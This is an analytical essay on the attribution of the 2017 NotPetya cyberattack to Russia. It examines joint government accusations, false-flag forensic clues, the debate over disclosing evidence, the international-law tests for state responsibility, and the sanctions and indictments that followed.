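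A joint statement also hides disagreement. In the example, if four assessors named Russia and the fifth did not, the odds would fall from 59,049 to 1 to 729 to 1. A real government that has doubts can decline to join without revealing them. But it may also stay silent because it wants to trade gas with Russia or avoid a quarrel, so silence doesn't prove dissent.

Repeating an ally's conclusion can have some value if the second government has seen the evidence and looked for flaws in it. But governments don't always do this before joining an accusation. When several countries blamed Russia in February 2020 for cyberattacks on Georgia, the Czech foreign ministry said that it did not have "the primary forensic evidence" but had no reason to doubt its allies, as Eichensehr records. The Czech statement added political support to the accusation but no new evidence.

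### Planted clues and corrected claims

The same deception can mislead several investigators. On 9 February 2018, six days before Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers called it Olympic Destroyer, and some soon noticed similarities to the tools of the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whom Britain had blamed for WannaCry.

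The most convincing match was in a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into each program, listing the components that went into it. In one Olympic Destroyer file, this record was identical to one in a known Lazarus tool. Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the program itself and found that it described an older version of Microsoft's tools than the one that had built the program. Someone had evidently copied the record from the Lazarus tool to mislead investigators. In October 2020 Britain and the United States blamed the attack on Unit 74455, the same GRU unit they held responsible for NotPetya.

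Five firms could each have done their own analysis, relied on this record, and named North Korea in good faith. The investigators avoided this mistake by checking the clue against other evidence that the forger had neglected to change. Framing Russia for NotPetya in the same way would have been harder, because the links to TeleBots included a working backdoor and access to M.E.Doc's systems as well as similarities in code. But outsiders can't check the secret evidence in this way, so they have to hope that the agencies did.

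Officials can also introduce errors when they summarise an investigation for the public. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a hacking group it described as sponsored by the Chinese state. It listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other public bodies among the group's victims. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*).

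The department explained that the press release had gone further than the FBI affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the seizures. In the affidavit, the FBI alleged that the hackers had targeted all these bodies but broken into only some. It described intrusions in September 2024 at three national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices. The attempt on NASA had failed because the agency had already patched its software. On the day of the original announcement, the FBI, NSA and CNMF had also issued a technical advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). According to Vicens and Satter, it listed an attempt on the Senate in March 2026 as unsuccessful.

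The correction changed the list of confirmed break-ins but not the accusation against China, which China also rejected. Its foreign ministry complained that the American statement "lacks factual evidence", as quoted in The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (2026). The headline suggests that Chinese protests prompted the revision, but the department attributed it to the mismatch with the affidavit.

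Anyone who read both documents could see that mismatch. The FBI's claims in the affidavit could be wrong, but publishing them let outsiders hold the government to specific claims. No government published a comparable document about NotPetya in February 2018. If a minister had overstated what the analysts had found, nobody outside government could have noticed.

### Should accusers have to publish their evidence?

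The UN experts agreed in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts should be substantiated, but did not say what that requires. Eichensehr proposes that a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack should have to disclose enough evidence for others to corroborate the accusation or show that it is wrong, and that states should make this a binding rule of international law.

Others could check the accusation by repeating the analysis or by combining the published evidence with their own. She compares the evidence required to the "more likely than not" standard, but adds that outsiders must be able to verify it. This minimum would apply even if the accuser wanted only to embarrass the culprit. A government planning a severe response would need stronger proof.

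Eichensehr's main argument is that if accusations need no evidence, false ones can distort customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as law. For example, if the power failed in a large city, the government could falsely blame another state without giving details. The accused state would have nothing specific to refute, and the accuser could then claim that states already attack each other's power grids and use that claim to justify doing so itself. Eichensehr also expects officials to take more care if they know that others will examine their work, and she points out that "trust us" persuades only a government's allies.

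The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands deny that any such legal duty exists, as does Canada. Eichensehr complains that the first four have not explained their reasons in detail, but the most obvious reason is the need to protect intelligence sources and methods. This objection is serious. If most attributions succeed because attackers make mistakes, publishing the evidence shows attackers which mistakes to avoid. If the evidence came from an informant, publishing it could get that person killed.

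Eichensehr accepts that governments sometimes need secrecy and may then have to forgo a public accusation. But she thinks they need secrecy less often than they suggest. American prosecutors have published detailed charges against foreign hackers, apparently without giving away too much, and governments can cite the work of private firms instead of revealing their own secrets. She would prefer fewer, believable accusations to a larger number that others can't check. She also warns that if governments don't set a standard, the public may come to expect as much detail from them as security firms provide.

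NotPetya shows where her proposal would be hardest to apply. Britain could have published the technical links to TeleBots and revealed almost nothing new, since ESET had already published them. But those links would have done little to settle the dispute, which was over whether Russia was responsible. To let others check that, the accusers would have had to disclose evidence about who the hackers worked for, probably their most sensitive material. The duty might have led to a better-supported accusation in February 2018, or to no accusation at all.

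Governments could at least state how many of them had investigated separately and whether they relied on the same sources, without revealing those sources. Outsiders would then know whether the accusation rested on something like five investigations or one, though this would not prove that Russia was guilty. The accusers would lose little by doing this, unless the answer made the coalition look weaker than its list of members suggests.

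Governments also sometimes show their evidence privately to allies before asking for their support. This can make an ally's agreement more meaningful, but it doesn't help the public or the countries that haven't seen the evidence, which are the most likely to be undecided.

### How far security firms fill the gap

Private firms publish much more evidence than governments do, and often sooner. In 2013 the American company Mandiant published a report accusing a Chinese military unit of stealing trade secrets, with technical appendices that other researchers could use. Eichensehr calls the report the gold standard. The US government did not charge any of the unit's members until more than a year later. In June 2016 CrowdStrike, another American firm, blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, which had hired it to investigate. Other firms examined samples of the malware and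 confirmed the finding within weeks. The US government accused Russia in October.

Firms also challenge governments' attributions. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures and withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, the company Norse claimed that a Sony insider was responsible. The FBI listened to Norse's case but stood by its conclusion, and later released more of its reasons. Eichensehr treats this as an example of outside checking working, because the public ended up with more evidence even though the challenge failed.

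Still, firms have their own interests. Accusing a foreign state is good marketing, which can tempt a company to rush. Many firms also have close ties to their home governments and may hesitate to accuse them. In 2020 the Chinese company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of having hacked Chinese targets for 11 years, a subject American companies have said less about. Firms also give the same hackers different names. Kaspersky calls one group of GRU hackers Sofacy, while FireEye calls it APT28, Microsoft calls it Strontium and CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear, so readers can easily misjudge how many separate findings there are.

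Firms are also not always independent of the parties to a conflict. Cisco Talos began its NotPetya investigation when intelligence partners in Ukraine asked for help, and ESET later shared its findings on Exaramel with Ukrainian investigators before publishing them. Such cooperation gives researchers evidence they couldn't otherwise get, but it also means one side in the conflict can influence what they see.

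A firm that publishes its reasoning can at least correct it in public, where other researchers can follow both the error and the correction. After the smaller ransomware outbreak of May 2017, ESET assumed that the attackers had tricked M.E.Doc users into opening something malicious. The company recognised its mistake only after NotPetya struck, when it concluded that the attackers probably had access to the update server.

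Outsiders can use the firms' work to check much of the governments' account of NotPetya. They can confirm that the attack came through M.E.Doc, that its ransom demand was a sham and that the attackers had probably attacked Ukraine before. ESET and Talos did not show who employed the attackers. Detailed public allegations about their employer came only in October 2020, when American prosecutors charged six GRU officers.

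## Does a joint accusation establish that a rule was broken?

A joint accusation does not legally establish that the accused state broke a rule, because it remains the accusers' own claim however many governments join. To show that Russia broke international law with NotPetya, the accusing governments would have to prove both that the attack was Russia's conduct and that it breached an obligation Russia owed to another state. In February 2018 they asserted that Russia was behind the attack, but said almost nothing about which obligation it had breached.

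### The two-part test

Under Article 2 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when international law treats the conduct as the state's own and that conduct breaches a duty the state owes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the articles. They are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat most of them as customary law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by two Chinese and two European lawyers, cites UN surveys that list about 400 court and tribunal decisions referring to the articles.

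If the GRU carried out the attack, attributing it to Russia is straightforward, because Article 4 covers a state's organs and Chen and colleagues give the GRU as an example of one. The only exception is an officer who hacks purely for private gain, which is unlikely here because NotPetya brought in only $10,000.

Private hackers would be a much harder case, because lawyers disagree about how much control Russia would need over them. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the particular operation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test for organised armed groups, which is met if the state supports a group and helps plan its activities. Some scholars want to apply that test to hackers, but Chen and colleagues think it premature to say that the law has changed.

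Under either test, giving hackers money, tools or shelter is not enough. Australia's accusation against "Russian state sponsored actors" would therefore meet neither test as it stands, because a sponsor may only provide money.

### Sovereignty and intervention

The most promising charge is that Russia violated Ukraine's sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the ban on using force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats sovereignty as a rule. NATO's cyber defence centre sponsored the manual, and the American lawyer Michael Schmitt led the experts who wrote it.

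Under the manual, a cyber operation can violate sovereignty by causing physical damage or loss of function, or by interfering with tasks that belong to government, such as collecting taxes. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) gives permanent loss of function as an example of a breach.

NotPetya fits this description well. It disabled computers in Ukrainian government offices and irreversibly encrypted their data. It also took the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant offline, according to Minárik. Because it spread through the program that companies used to file their taxes, it presumably interfered with tax collection too.

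France takes the broader view that any unauthorised penetration of computer systems on a state's territory may breach its sovereignty. If that is right, Russia could have violated Ukraine's sovereignty in April 2017, when the first compromised M.E.Doc update gave the intruders access, more than two months before they destroyed anything. Chatham House (2019) found it unclear whether every intrusion is a violation or only those above some threshold, and concluded that lawyers must assess each case separately. NotPetya did so much damage in Ukraine that it would probably pass any threshold based on effects.

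A more serious obstacle is the view that no such rule exists. In May 2018, three months after Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya, its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contains no rule of territorial sovereignty in cyberspace. So although Britain had accused Russia of "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", it did not think that violating sovereignty through a cyberattack was unlawful in itself. On the British view, Russia must have broken some other rule, which Britain has not identified.

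One candidate is the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, which covers only coercive intervention. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the ICJ called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention (Banks, *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*). The Tallinn experts define coercion as depriving a state of its freedom of choice, so that it acts, or refrains from acting, against its will. They agreed that an operation can be harmful and unfriendly without being coercive.

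Nobody has identified a decision that NotPetya was meant to force on Ukraine. The only demand was a sham request for bitcoin, addressed to the owners of infected computers. Perhaps the attackers wanted to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine, as Talos's view of the targets might suggest, or to punish the country for its policy towards Russia. But the accusers would have to infer either purpose from the damage, which makes this a weak charge.

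### Force and the law of armed conflict

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, a prohibition that CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* also describes as customary law. Lawyers usually decide whether a cyberattack is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional weapons. In July 2017 Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, concluded that NotPetya was not serious enough to be a use of force, according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*. Biller said that Western lawyers broadly agree about cyberattacks that kill, injure or cause physical damage. They disagree about those that permanently disable vital systems, and even more about those that do so temporarily.

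Schmitt and Biller wrote within weeks of the attack, before anyone knew its full extent. Later estimates put the losses in the billions of dollars, which somewhat strengthens the argument for calling the attack a use of force. But the losses were overwhelmingly of data and business, and the comparison with conventional weapons is mainly about death and physical destruction.

The law of armed conflict applied between Russia and Ukraine regardless of how serious NotPetya was, because they had been in an armed conflict since 2014. Schmitt and Biller argued that NotPetya was a war crime if Russia was responsible and if it counted as an "attack" under that law. It struck civilian targets such as banks, media organisations and healthcare networks, and its makers could not confine it to military ones. Some victims, such as airports and power companies, may also have served the Ukrainian military,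 but Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence that disabling them gave Russia a military advantage. CyberScoop's headline called NotPetya a "likely war crime", which leaves out the condition that it must count as an "attack".

International humanitarian law defines an attack as an "act of violence against the adversary". Lawyers traditionally took this to mean an act expected to kill, injure or cause physical damage. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UN study (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), found that 24 states had mentioned the concept in their published legal positions on cyberspace. Twelve accept, in some form, that an operation can be an attack without causing physical damage. Six require effects like those of a conventional attack, and the other six have not taken a side.

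These views lead to different answers about NotPetya, because it ruined data but left most machines repairable. Maersk got 45,000 PCs working again by reinstalling their software. On the narrower view, a loss of function counts only if someone has to replace physical components. But Costa Rica thinks encrypting data with ransomware could be an attack, and Germany does not require physical damage.

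Several of the governments that condemned Russia in 2018 take the narrower view, including Britain, Denmark, Australia and New Zealand, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Denmark asks whether a cyber operation "produces effects similar to those of a kinetic attack", meaning one with physical weapons. By their own definitions, these four governments would have struggled to call NotPetya an attack, and therefore a war crime of the kind Schmitt and Biller described.

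States have said even less about whether data is an "object" that the law protects, and only 11 have addressed the question. Seven think it is, two think it is not, and two want further study. If data is an object, wiping a civilian bank's records is an attack on a civilian object even if no computer is damaged.

In February 2018, the accusing governments could have made a simpler argument, but none did. According to Biggio and Kastelic, military operations that fall short of an attack must still be directed only at military objectives, and those who carry them out must take constant care to spare civilians. There are exceptions for spying and propaganda, but wiping a bank's computers is neither. On this reading, Russia broke the law if its military deliberately wiped the computers of Ukrainian banks, whether or not that was an "attack".

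### What a court would ask for

In court, the state that brings the claim normally has to prove it. Some writers argue that in cyberattack cases, a state should instead have to prove that it was not responsible for an operation launched from its networks, because it has better access to the evidence. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law. The 2015 UN report also counts against this, since it warned that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

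How much proof the claimant needs depends on the court and the charge. Sometimes it only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A stricter standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, requires it to show that the claim is highly probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The ICJ has required proof close to the criminal standard for the gravest charges. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and had not cooperated fully with the Yugoslavia tribunal (press release on *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2007). But it did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide itself, although Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces who did.

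A charge that Russia violated Ukraine's sovereignty is much less grave than a charge of genocide, so a court would probably require less proof. An accusation of war crimes might require more proof than the sovereignty charge. The NCSC's "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent, which is well above "more likely than not". But judges could not simply adopt that figure. They would want to see the evidence and hear Russia's answer to it.

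A minister's statement would do little to meet this demand. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ gave particular weight to statements in which senior officials acknowledged facts damaging to their own state, because it could treat these as admissions. That reason for believing a statement doesn't apply when a minister accuses a rival. Statements from five more governments would help only if those governments had evidence of their own.

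The accusers might also have obtained their best evidence illegally, for instance by hacking into Russian computers. That would not necessarily keep it out of court. In 1949 the ICJ condemned the way Britain had gathered evidence in Albanian waters, but still relied on that evidence. For accusations made outside court, the Chinese members of Chen's group think that a state should not rely on illegally obtained evidence. The European members would allow it, but would hold the state responsible for any law it broke to get the evidence.

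### Each state as its own judge

Without a court, each state decides for itself whether another has wronged it, and its decision doesn't bind anyone else. Russia is legally free to reject Britain's conclusion, and an undecided government may believe either country. When several governments announce the same conclusion, they may gain political support, but none of them gains authority over Russia.

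Governments and lawyers disagree about how certain a state must be before it acts on its own judgement. The European members of Chen's group say that international law sets no particular standard of proof outside court. Their Chinese colleagues think there must be some minimum, but admit that it may be impossible to define. Germany refers to "a sufficient level of confidence", and Estonia to reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil insists that the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks does not justify lowering the standard. Scholars generally think that a state needs more proof for a more severe response.

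Many responses require no proof of a breach. A state may lawfully protest, expel diplomats or impose many kinds of economic sanctions even if the other state has done nothing illegal. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

A countermeasure is different because it would normally be illegal. Suppose Ukraine had disabled a Russian government network in response to NotPetya. Ukraine could justify this only by showing that Russia had first violated its rights. It would also normally have had to warn Russia and aim to make Russia comply with the law, since countermeasures may not serve as punishment. The right to take countermeasures belongs primarily to the injured state, and governments disagree about whether its allies may take them on its behalf.

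A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country commits a wrongful act of its own. According to Banks, this is so even if it had good reasons for its mistake. A state could therefore meet the American standard of 2016, which requires only that it act reasonably on the information it has, and still be liable if it turns out to be wrong. If it acts when it is 95 percent sure who was responsible, it takes up to a one-in-twenty risk of illegally harming an innocent country.

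The state can reduce this risk by investigating longer, but Banks points out that a late countermeasure may look like punishment. NotPetya spread from M.E.Doc's server for about three hours, and most of the accusers spoke nearly eight months later, when a countermeasure could no longer have stopped the attack. A countermeasure might still have been lawful if its purpose was to make Russia pay compensation or end a continuing campaign.

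A government that only makes an accusation takes far less risk than one that also retaliates. None of the states that have published legal positions accepts a duty to disclose its evidence. Chen and colleagues report that a false accusation may not be a wrongful act if no countermeasure or military response follows, although the accuser can lose credibility. This helps explain why the governments that accused Russia in 2018 could do so without citing a breach of international law. They needed to cite one only if they planned a response that would otherwise be illegal.

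### Accusations as proposals for new rules

*Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2020) observes that states rarely invoke international law when they complain about one another's cyber operations. The accusations also seem to produce little shame, since the accused deny them or refuse to comment. The paper explains this by comparing cyberattacks with abuses such as torture. Because there is an established rule against torture, a government accused of it usually denies the facts or claims that its conduct was something else, rather than defending torture. The rules in cyberspace are less settled, so an accuser often has to persuade others that a rule exists as well as that someone broke it.

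They argue that accusations can still help to create rules. An accusation can be an "opening bid", in which the accuser describes what happened and implies that no state should do it. The accused state and the rest of the world may then accept the proposed rule, accept it only for some cases, or reject it. Over time, these exchanges may or may not produce a shared norm.

A norm could later become law. Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief called *opinio juris*. According to Eichensehr's Jotwell review of their article, Finnemore and Hollis think accusations may begin as a mere habit, but if they persist and spread, states may come to treat them as evidence of what the law forbids.

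The NotPetya statements can be read as mild support for the idea that a norm against such attacks already existed. The accusers condemned a reckless attack on civilian businesses and infrastructure. Russia denied responsibility and said the accusers had no evidence, but as far as its published replies show, it did not claim a right to carry out such attacks. Its response resembles that of a government accused of torture. The support is only mild because a guilty state loses nothing by denying an accusation and commits itself to very little.

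It is harder for accusations to create law than to create norms. Finnemore and Hollis observe that governments avoid legal language when they accuse one another. If so, the accusations are poor evidence of what governments believe the law to be. This counts against the more ambitious part of Finnemore and Hollis's theory, that accusations can help create law, at least until accusers begin to say which law they think the other state broke.

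Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, had already found reason to doubt that this would happen soon. They examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013, to see whether states followed its rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and found that some states wanted legal certainty more than others. But they thought governments might become more interested in the rules as they saw more need to respond to cyberattacks together.

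A government may have good reasons for its silence. Shany and Schmitt suggest that victims may be embarrassed, may not want to reveal what they can detect, or may fear pressure at home to retaliate. If a government that carries out cyber operations itself, such as Britain or the United States, declared a certain kind of intrusion illegal, others could hold its own agencies to the same rule. Some governments also prefer to deter attackers without legal constraints. Shany and Schmitt add that there is no trusted international body to confirm the facts behind a legal claim.

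Finnemore and Hollis's theory also strengthens Eichensehr's warning that false accusations can distort the law. The Chinese members of Chen's group have a more immediate worry, that accusations without evidence are more likely to be wrong and could lead to unjustified countermeasures or even military action. Both concerns apply to NotPetya even if the accusers were right about Russia, because a later accuser with a weaker case could cite the February 2018 accusations as an example of governments acting together on evidence they had not shown to anyone else.

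### Georgia, February 2020

Two years after the NotPetya statements, governments had another chance to say which rule a cyberattack had broken, as well as who was responsible. On 28 October 2019, attackers had disrupted thousands of websites in Georgia, including those of the president and the courts. Many of the sites showed a picture of former president Mikheil Saakashvili with the words "I'll be back". The attackers also interrupted television broadcasts.

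On 20 February 2020 Georgia, Britain, the United States and others blamed Unit 74455 of Russia's GRU for cyberattacks on Georgia. Just Security's *Russian Cyber Attacks Against Georgia, Public Attributions and Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union eventually issued statements. France and Germany did not issue their own. The UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020) named the unit, put the probability that the GRU was responsible at "95% +" and listed NotPetya among the unit's earlier attacks.

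The accusers were more precise than in 2018 about who had done it, but most of them were still vague about the law:

| Government | What it said Russia had violated |
|---|---|
| Georgia | Its sovereignty, which the attack was "infringing", and "international norms and principles" |
| Czech Republic | State sovereignty, in "a clear violation" |
| United Kingdom | No specific rule; the attack was "an attempt to undermine Georgia's sovereignty" |
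| Australia, Canada and Latvia | International law, with no specific obligation |
| Netherlands and New Zealand | Norms of responsible behaviour in general |
| United States | No rule; the attack contradicted Russia's claim to be a responsible actor |

Several governments now referred directly to international law, which was some progress, since only Estonia had done so in February 2018. But only Georgia and the Czech Republic came close to naming a legal rule and saying that Russia had broken it, and neither made a strong legal case.

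Georgia's leaders described the attack inconsistently. The government statement called it an infringement of sovereignty, according to The Caravel's *Russian Military Unit Behind Huge Cyberattacks on Georgia*, but the prime minister called it an attempt to undermine sovereignty. The foreign minister also spoke of "an attempt on the territorial integrity and sovereignty of Georgia", as JAMnews' *Russian military behind cyberattacks on Georgia* reported. These statements leave open the legal question of whether Russia had violated Georgia's sovereignty or only tried to. The Czech Republic made the clearest legal charge, in a post on Twitter, but it based its legal judgment on facts taken from its allies.

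Britain's statement was the hardest to interpret. The foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, urged Russia to become a partner "which respects international law", but Britain's own view was that sovereignty is not a rule Russia could break. Just Security could not identify which rule Raab had in mind. Disabling and defacing websites was not comparable to using conventional weapons, so it was not a use of force. Nor was it a prohibited intervention, because it did not force Georgia to make any particular decision. The attack may therefore have been legal unless sovereignty is a rule, in which case Russia probably broke it, because the attackers disrupted the work of courts and government offices.

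The article concludes that the accusers missed an opportunity by not naming the rule. If they had, they could have formally demanded that Russia stop breaking it, and Georgia would have had a basis for countermeasures. That is right, but the accusers would have had to agree on what the law was before they could make a shared legal charge. Britain rejected the rule that Georgia and the Czech Republic invoked, so a joint statement could include all three only if it was vague about the law.

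Russia called the accusations "unsubstantiated and politically motivated". Its embassy in Australia added that cyberspace should be regulated by consensus and international law, not by "rules" that "a handful of states" had drafted and imposed. This went further than Russia's reply over NotPetya, because it disputed the accusers' right to set the rules as well as their facts. In Finnemore and Hollis's terms, Russia rejected the bid. The accusers had made this reply easier by citing no rule that Russia had already accepted.

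Governments have since become more willing to explain their legal views, though often in documents separate from their accusations. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Biggio and Kastelic. A government can commit itself to a rule in a position paper without having to prove that anyone broke it.

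## What did sanctions bodies, prosecutors and courts do with the NotPetya attribution?

The governments that blamed Russia in February 2018 announced no specific penalty. Over the next six years, the US Treasury and the European Union imposed sanctions, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers, and two companies fought their insurers over whether their policies covered an attack by Russia. None of this led to a court ruling on who was behind NotPetya, and proving Russia's role would not have helped one large group of insurers win their case.

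### The US sanctions of March 2018

On 15 March 2018, four weeks after the White House promised "international consequences", the US Treasury imposed sanctions on five organisations and 19 people. Its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, lists three of the organisations and 13 of the people over a social media campaign aimed at American voters. Only the GRU's entry mentions NotPetya. According to the Treasury, the Russian military, "of which the GRU is a part", was "directly responsible" for the attack.

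This connected the GRU to NotPetya in an official text, which none of the Five Eyes statements had done, although the Treasury still blamed the Russian military as a whole. The Treasury published no new evidence and supported its claim about the Russian military by citing the White House and British statements of 15 February.

These sanctions block any property the target has under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with it. But the GRU and four of the six officials on the list had been under US sanctions since December 2016. The two new names were Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov, whom the Treasury described only as senior GRU officials. It did not allege that any of the six had personally taken part in NotPetya.

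### How the EU came to list Unit 74455

The EU took much longer to name anyone. On 16 April 2018 its foreign ministers condemned the malicious use of information technology, "including in Wannacry and NotPetya", but did not mention Russia. Britain, Denmark and Estonia, all EU members at the time, had already blamed Russia, so other members were presumably reluctant to. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on malicious cyber activities* (2018), which are mostly about rules, the ministers affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and cited the 2015 UN report for the principle that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. Most of the governments that blamed Russia in February had not cited any law.

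The EU had no sanctions designed for cyberattacks until May 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) allowed member governments to ban people from entering the EU and to freeze the assets of people and organisations. These sanctions can target those responsible for an attack, those who supported it, and their associates. The attack must come from outside the EU and have a "significant effect". Governments may also impose the sanctions for attacks on countries outside the EU, such as Ukraine.

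Any of seven factors can make an effect significant:

- the scale or severity of the disruption
- the number of people or organisations affected
- the number of member states concerned
- the economic loss
- the attackers' own profit
- the amount or nature of the data stolen
- the commercial sensitivity of the data

NotPetya easily meets the first four criteria. All seven concern what an attack did or what the attackers gained, so governments can impose sanctions without deciding whether any state broke international law.

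A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a name for the sanctions list, and every member government must agree. The Council must then give the listed person or body its reasons and a chance to respond, and must review its decision if it receives a response or substantial new evidence. A listed party can also ask the EU's courts to annul the listing. In a 2013 terrorism case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the stated reasons have a solid enough factual basis.

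The accused therefore has a right to make the accuser defend its evidence before a judge, which the February 2018 statements did not offer. Unit 74455 does not appear to have used this right, which would have required Russian military intelligence to argue in an EU court about what its hackers had been doing.

The EU made the first listings on 30 July 2020, three years after the attack, imposing sanctions on six people and three organisations. One of the organisations was the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, or Unit 74455. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020), it was "responsible for" NotPetya and for the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in the winters of 2015 and 2016.

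The Council's published reasons are thin. It first stated that the hacking group Sandworm had carried out NotPetya, as security firms had already argued in detail. It then stated that the GRU centre "has an active role" in Sandworm's activities and "can be linked to" the group. Outsiders could not check the GRU link in 2018, and the Council gave no evidence for it. "Can be linked to" is also a much weaker claim than "responsible for". The Council also described NotPetya as ransomware, although analysts had shown within days of the attack that its makers could not restore the files.

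The same decision contains a far better supported accusation. It lists four GRU officers by name, date of birth and passport number for trying to break into the Wi-Fi of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague in 2018, an attempt that Dutch military intelligence interrupted. It lists no individual officer for NotPetya. The travel ban applies only to people, so Unit 74455 faced only a freeze on any assets it had in the EU.

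### Why the EU says this is not attribution

The preamble to the 2019 decision includes an unusual disclaimer that sanctions do "not amount to" attributing an attack to a foreign state, which is "a sovereign political decision taken on a case-by-case basis". Each member state is free to make that decision for itself.

The Italian legal scholars Poli and Sommario (2023), in *The Rationale and the Perils of Failing to Invoke State Responsibility*, point out that the EU can target foreign governments under its sanctions regimes for chemical weapons and human rights abuses, but not under its regime for cyberattacks. Their main explanation is that member governments did not want the EU to decide for them whether a state was responsible. Some of those governments cannot check forensic evidence themselves and may not trust another member's account of it. The EU has no common standard for such evidence,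 and Poli and Sommario add that it depends on American and British intelligence to trace attacks to states.

This explains how 27 governments could agree to the listing. A government that would never have publicly accused Russia could vote to freeze a military unit's assets. But their agreement adds little to the evidence, because a government may vote for a listing even if it can't check the claim behind it.

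The disclaimer makes less sense legally. Unit 74455 is an organ of the Russian state, so if the Council was right that the unit carried out NotPetya, then legally Russia did. The disclaimer only means that the EU itself is not making that legal claim, and that a member government can support the sanctions without making it.

The distinction matters more when the EU lists a private company or a criminal gang, because it can then punish the hackers and leave open whether a state controlled them. In the same decision, the EU listed a Chinese firm accused of supporting a spying campaign.

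### The indictment of October 2020

The most detailed official account came from American prosecutors. On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 for NotPetya and a series of other attacks, and the charges became public four days later. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), prosecutors gave the unit's address outside Moscow, in a building known within the GRU as "the Tower", and accused four of the six officers of writing parts of NotPetya:

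- Pavel Frolov worked on the code that let the malware spread through flaws in Windows. He had also worked on KillDisk, the program that destroyed files at Ukraine's finance ministry in December 2016.
- Sergey Detistov, a captain, worked on the code that restarted infected machines and deleted their logs.
- Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, who led a development team, wrote other components. Prosecutors also accused both men of working on Olympic Destroyer, the malware with the forged North Korean clue.

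According to the indictment, three of these men began studying M.E.Doc and the identity numbers of Ukrainian companies around April 2017, and on 27 June the conspirators redirected M.E.Doc's customers to a server in France. Andrienko, Pliskin and others then "celebrated the attack".

These claims address what had been missing from the public case. ESET had noticed in 2017 that NotPetya and KillDisk looked for similar file types. Prosecutors now named a GRU officer who, they alleged, had worked on both.

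Some of the indictment's technical claims closely match what security firms had found. It puts the malware's distribution between 12:14 and 15:31 Moscow time, within minutes of the times Cisco Talos had found in M.E.Doc's logs. But this may not be independent confirmation, because the Justice Department thanked Talos for its help in the press release *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, along with Google, the Ukrainian authorities and British intelligence. It also thanked New Zealand, which in 2018 had not claimed to have any evidence of its own. The department did not specify which attacks each of them had helped investigate.

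Prosecutors did not disclose how they knew the rest, such as what Andrienko searched for or that he celebrated, so readers can't verify these claims. Still, the claims are specific enough that Russia could have tried to disprove them, for instance by showing that Frolov had never worked for the unit.

A grand jury's approval is also weak confirmation of the attribution. Grand jurors normally hear only the prosecution's side, and they decide whether there is probable cause to bring charges, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. The U.S. Department of Justice described the charges as "merely accusations". Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so a trial is unlikely unless one of the six defendants travels abroad.

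Even a conviction would not formally establish that Russia had broken international law. Only the officers are defendants, and they are charged with crimes under American law, such as conspiracy, wire fraud and damaging protected computers. Prosecutors had to show harm to victims in the United States, and they relied partly on the harm to Heritage Valley, a group of hospitals and clinics near Pittsburgh.

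NotPetya reached Heritage Valley through a connection to another organisation's infected network. Staff couldn't open patients' histories or laboratory results, and they lost their surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week. Heritage Valley spent more than $2 million recovering. The governments' statements of February 2018 had described mainly financial and infrastructure damage, and the indictment added a detailed account of disrupted medical care. A New Jersey court later said it had seen no evidence that NotPetya injured or killed anyone.

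### Merck and the war exclusion

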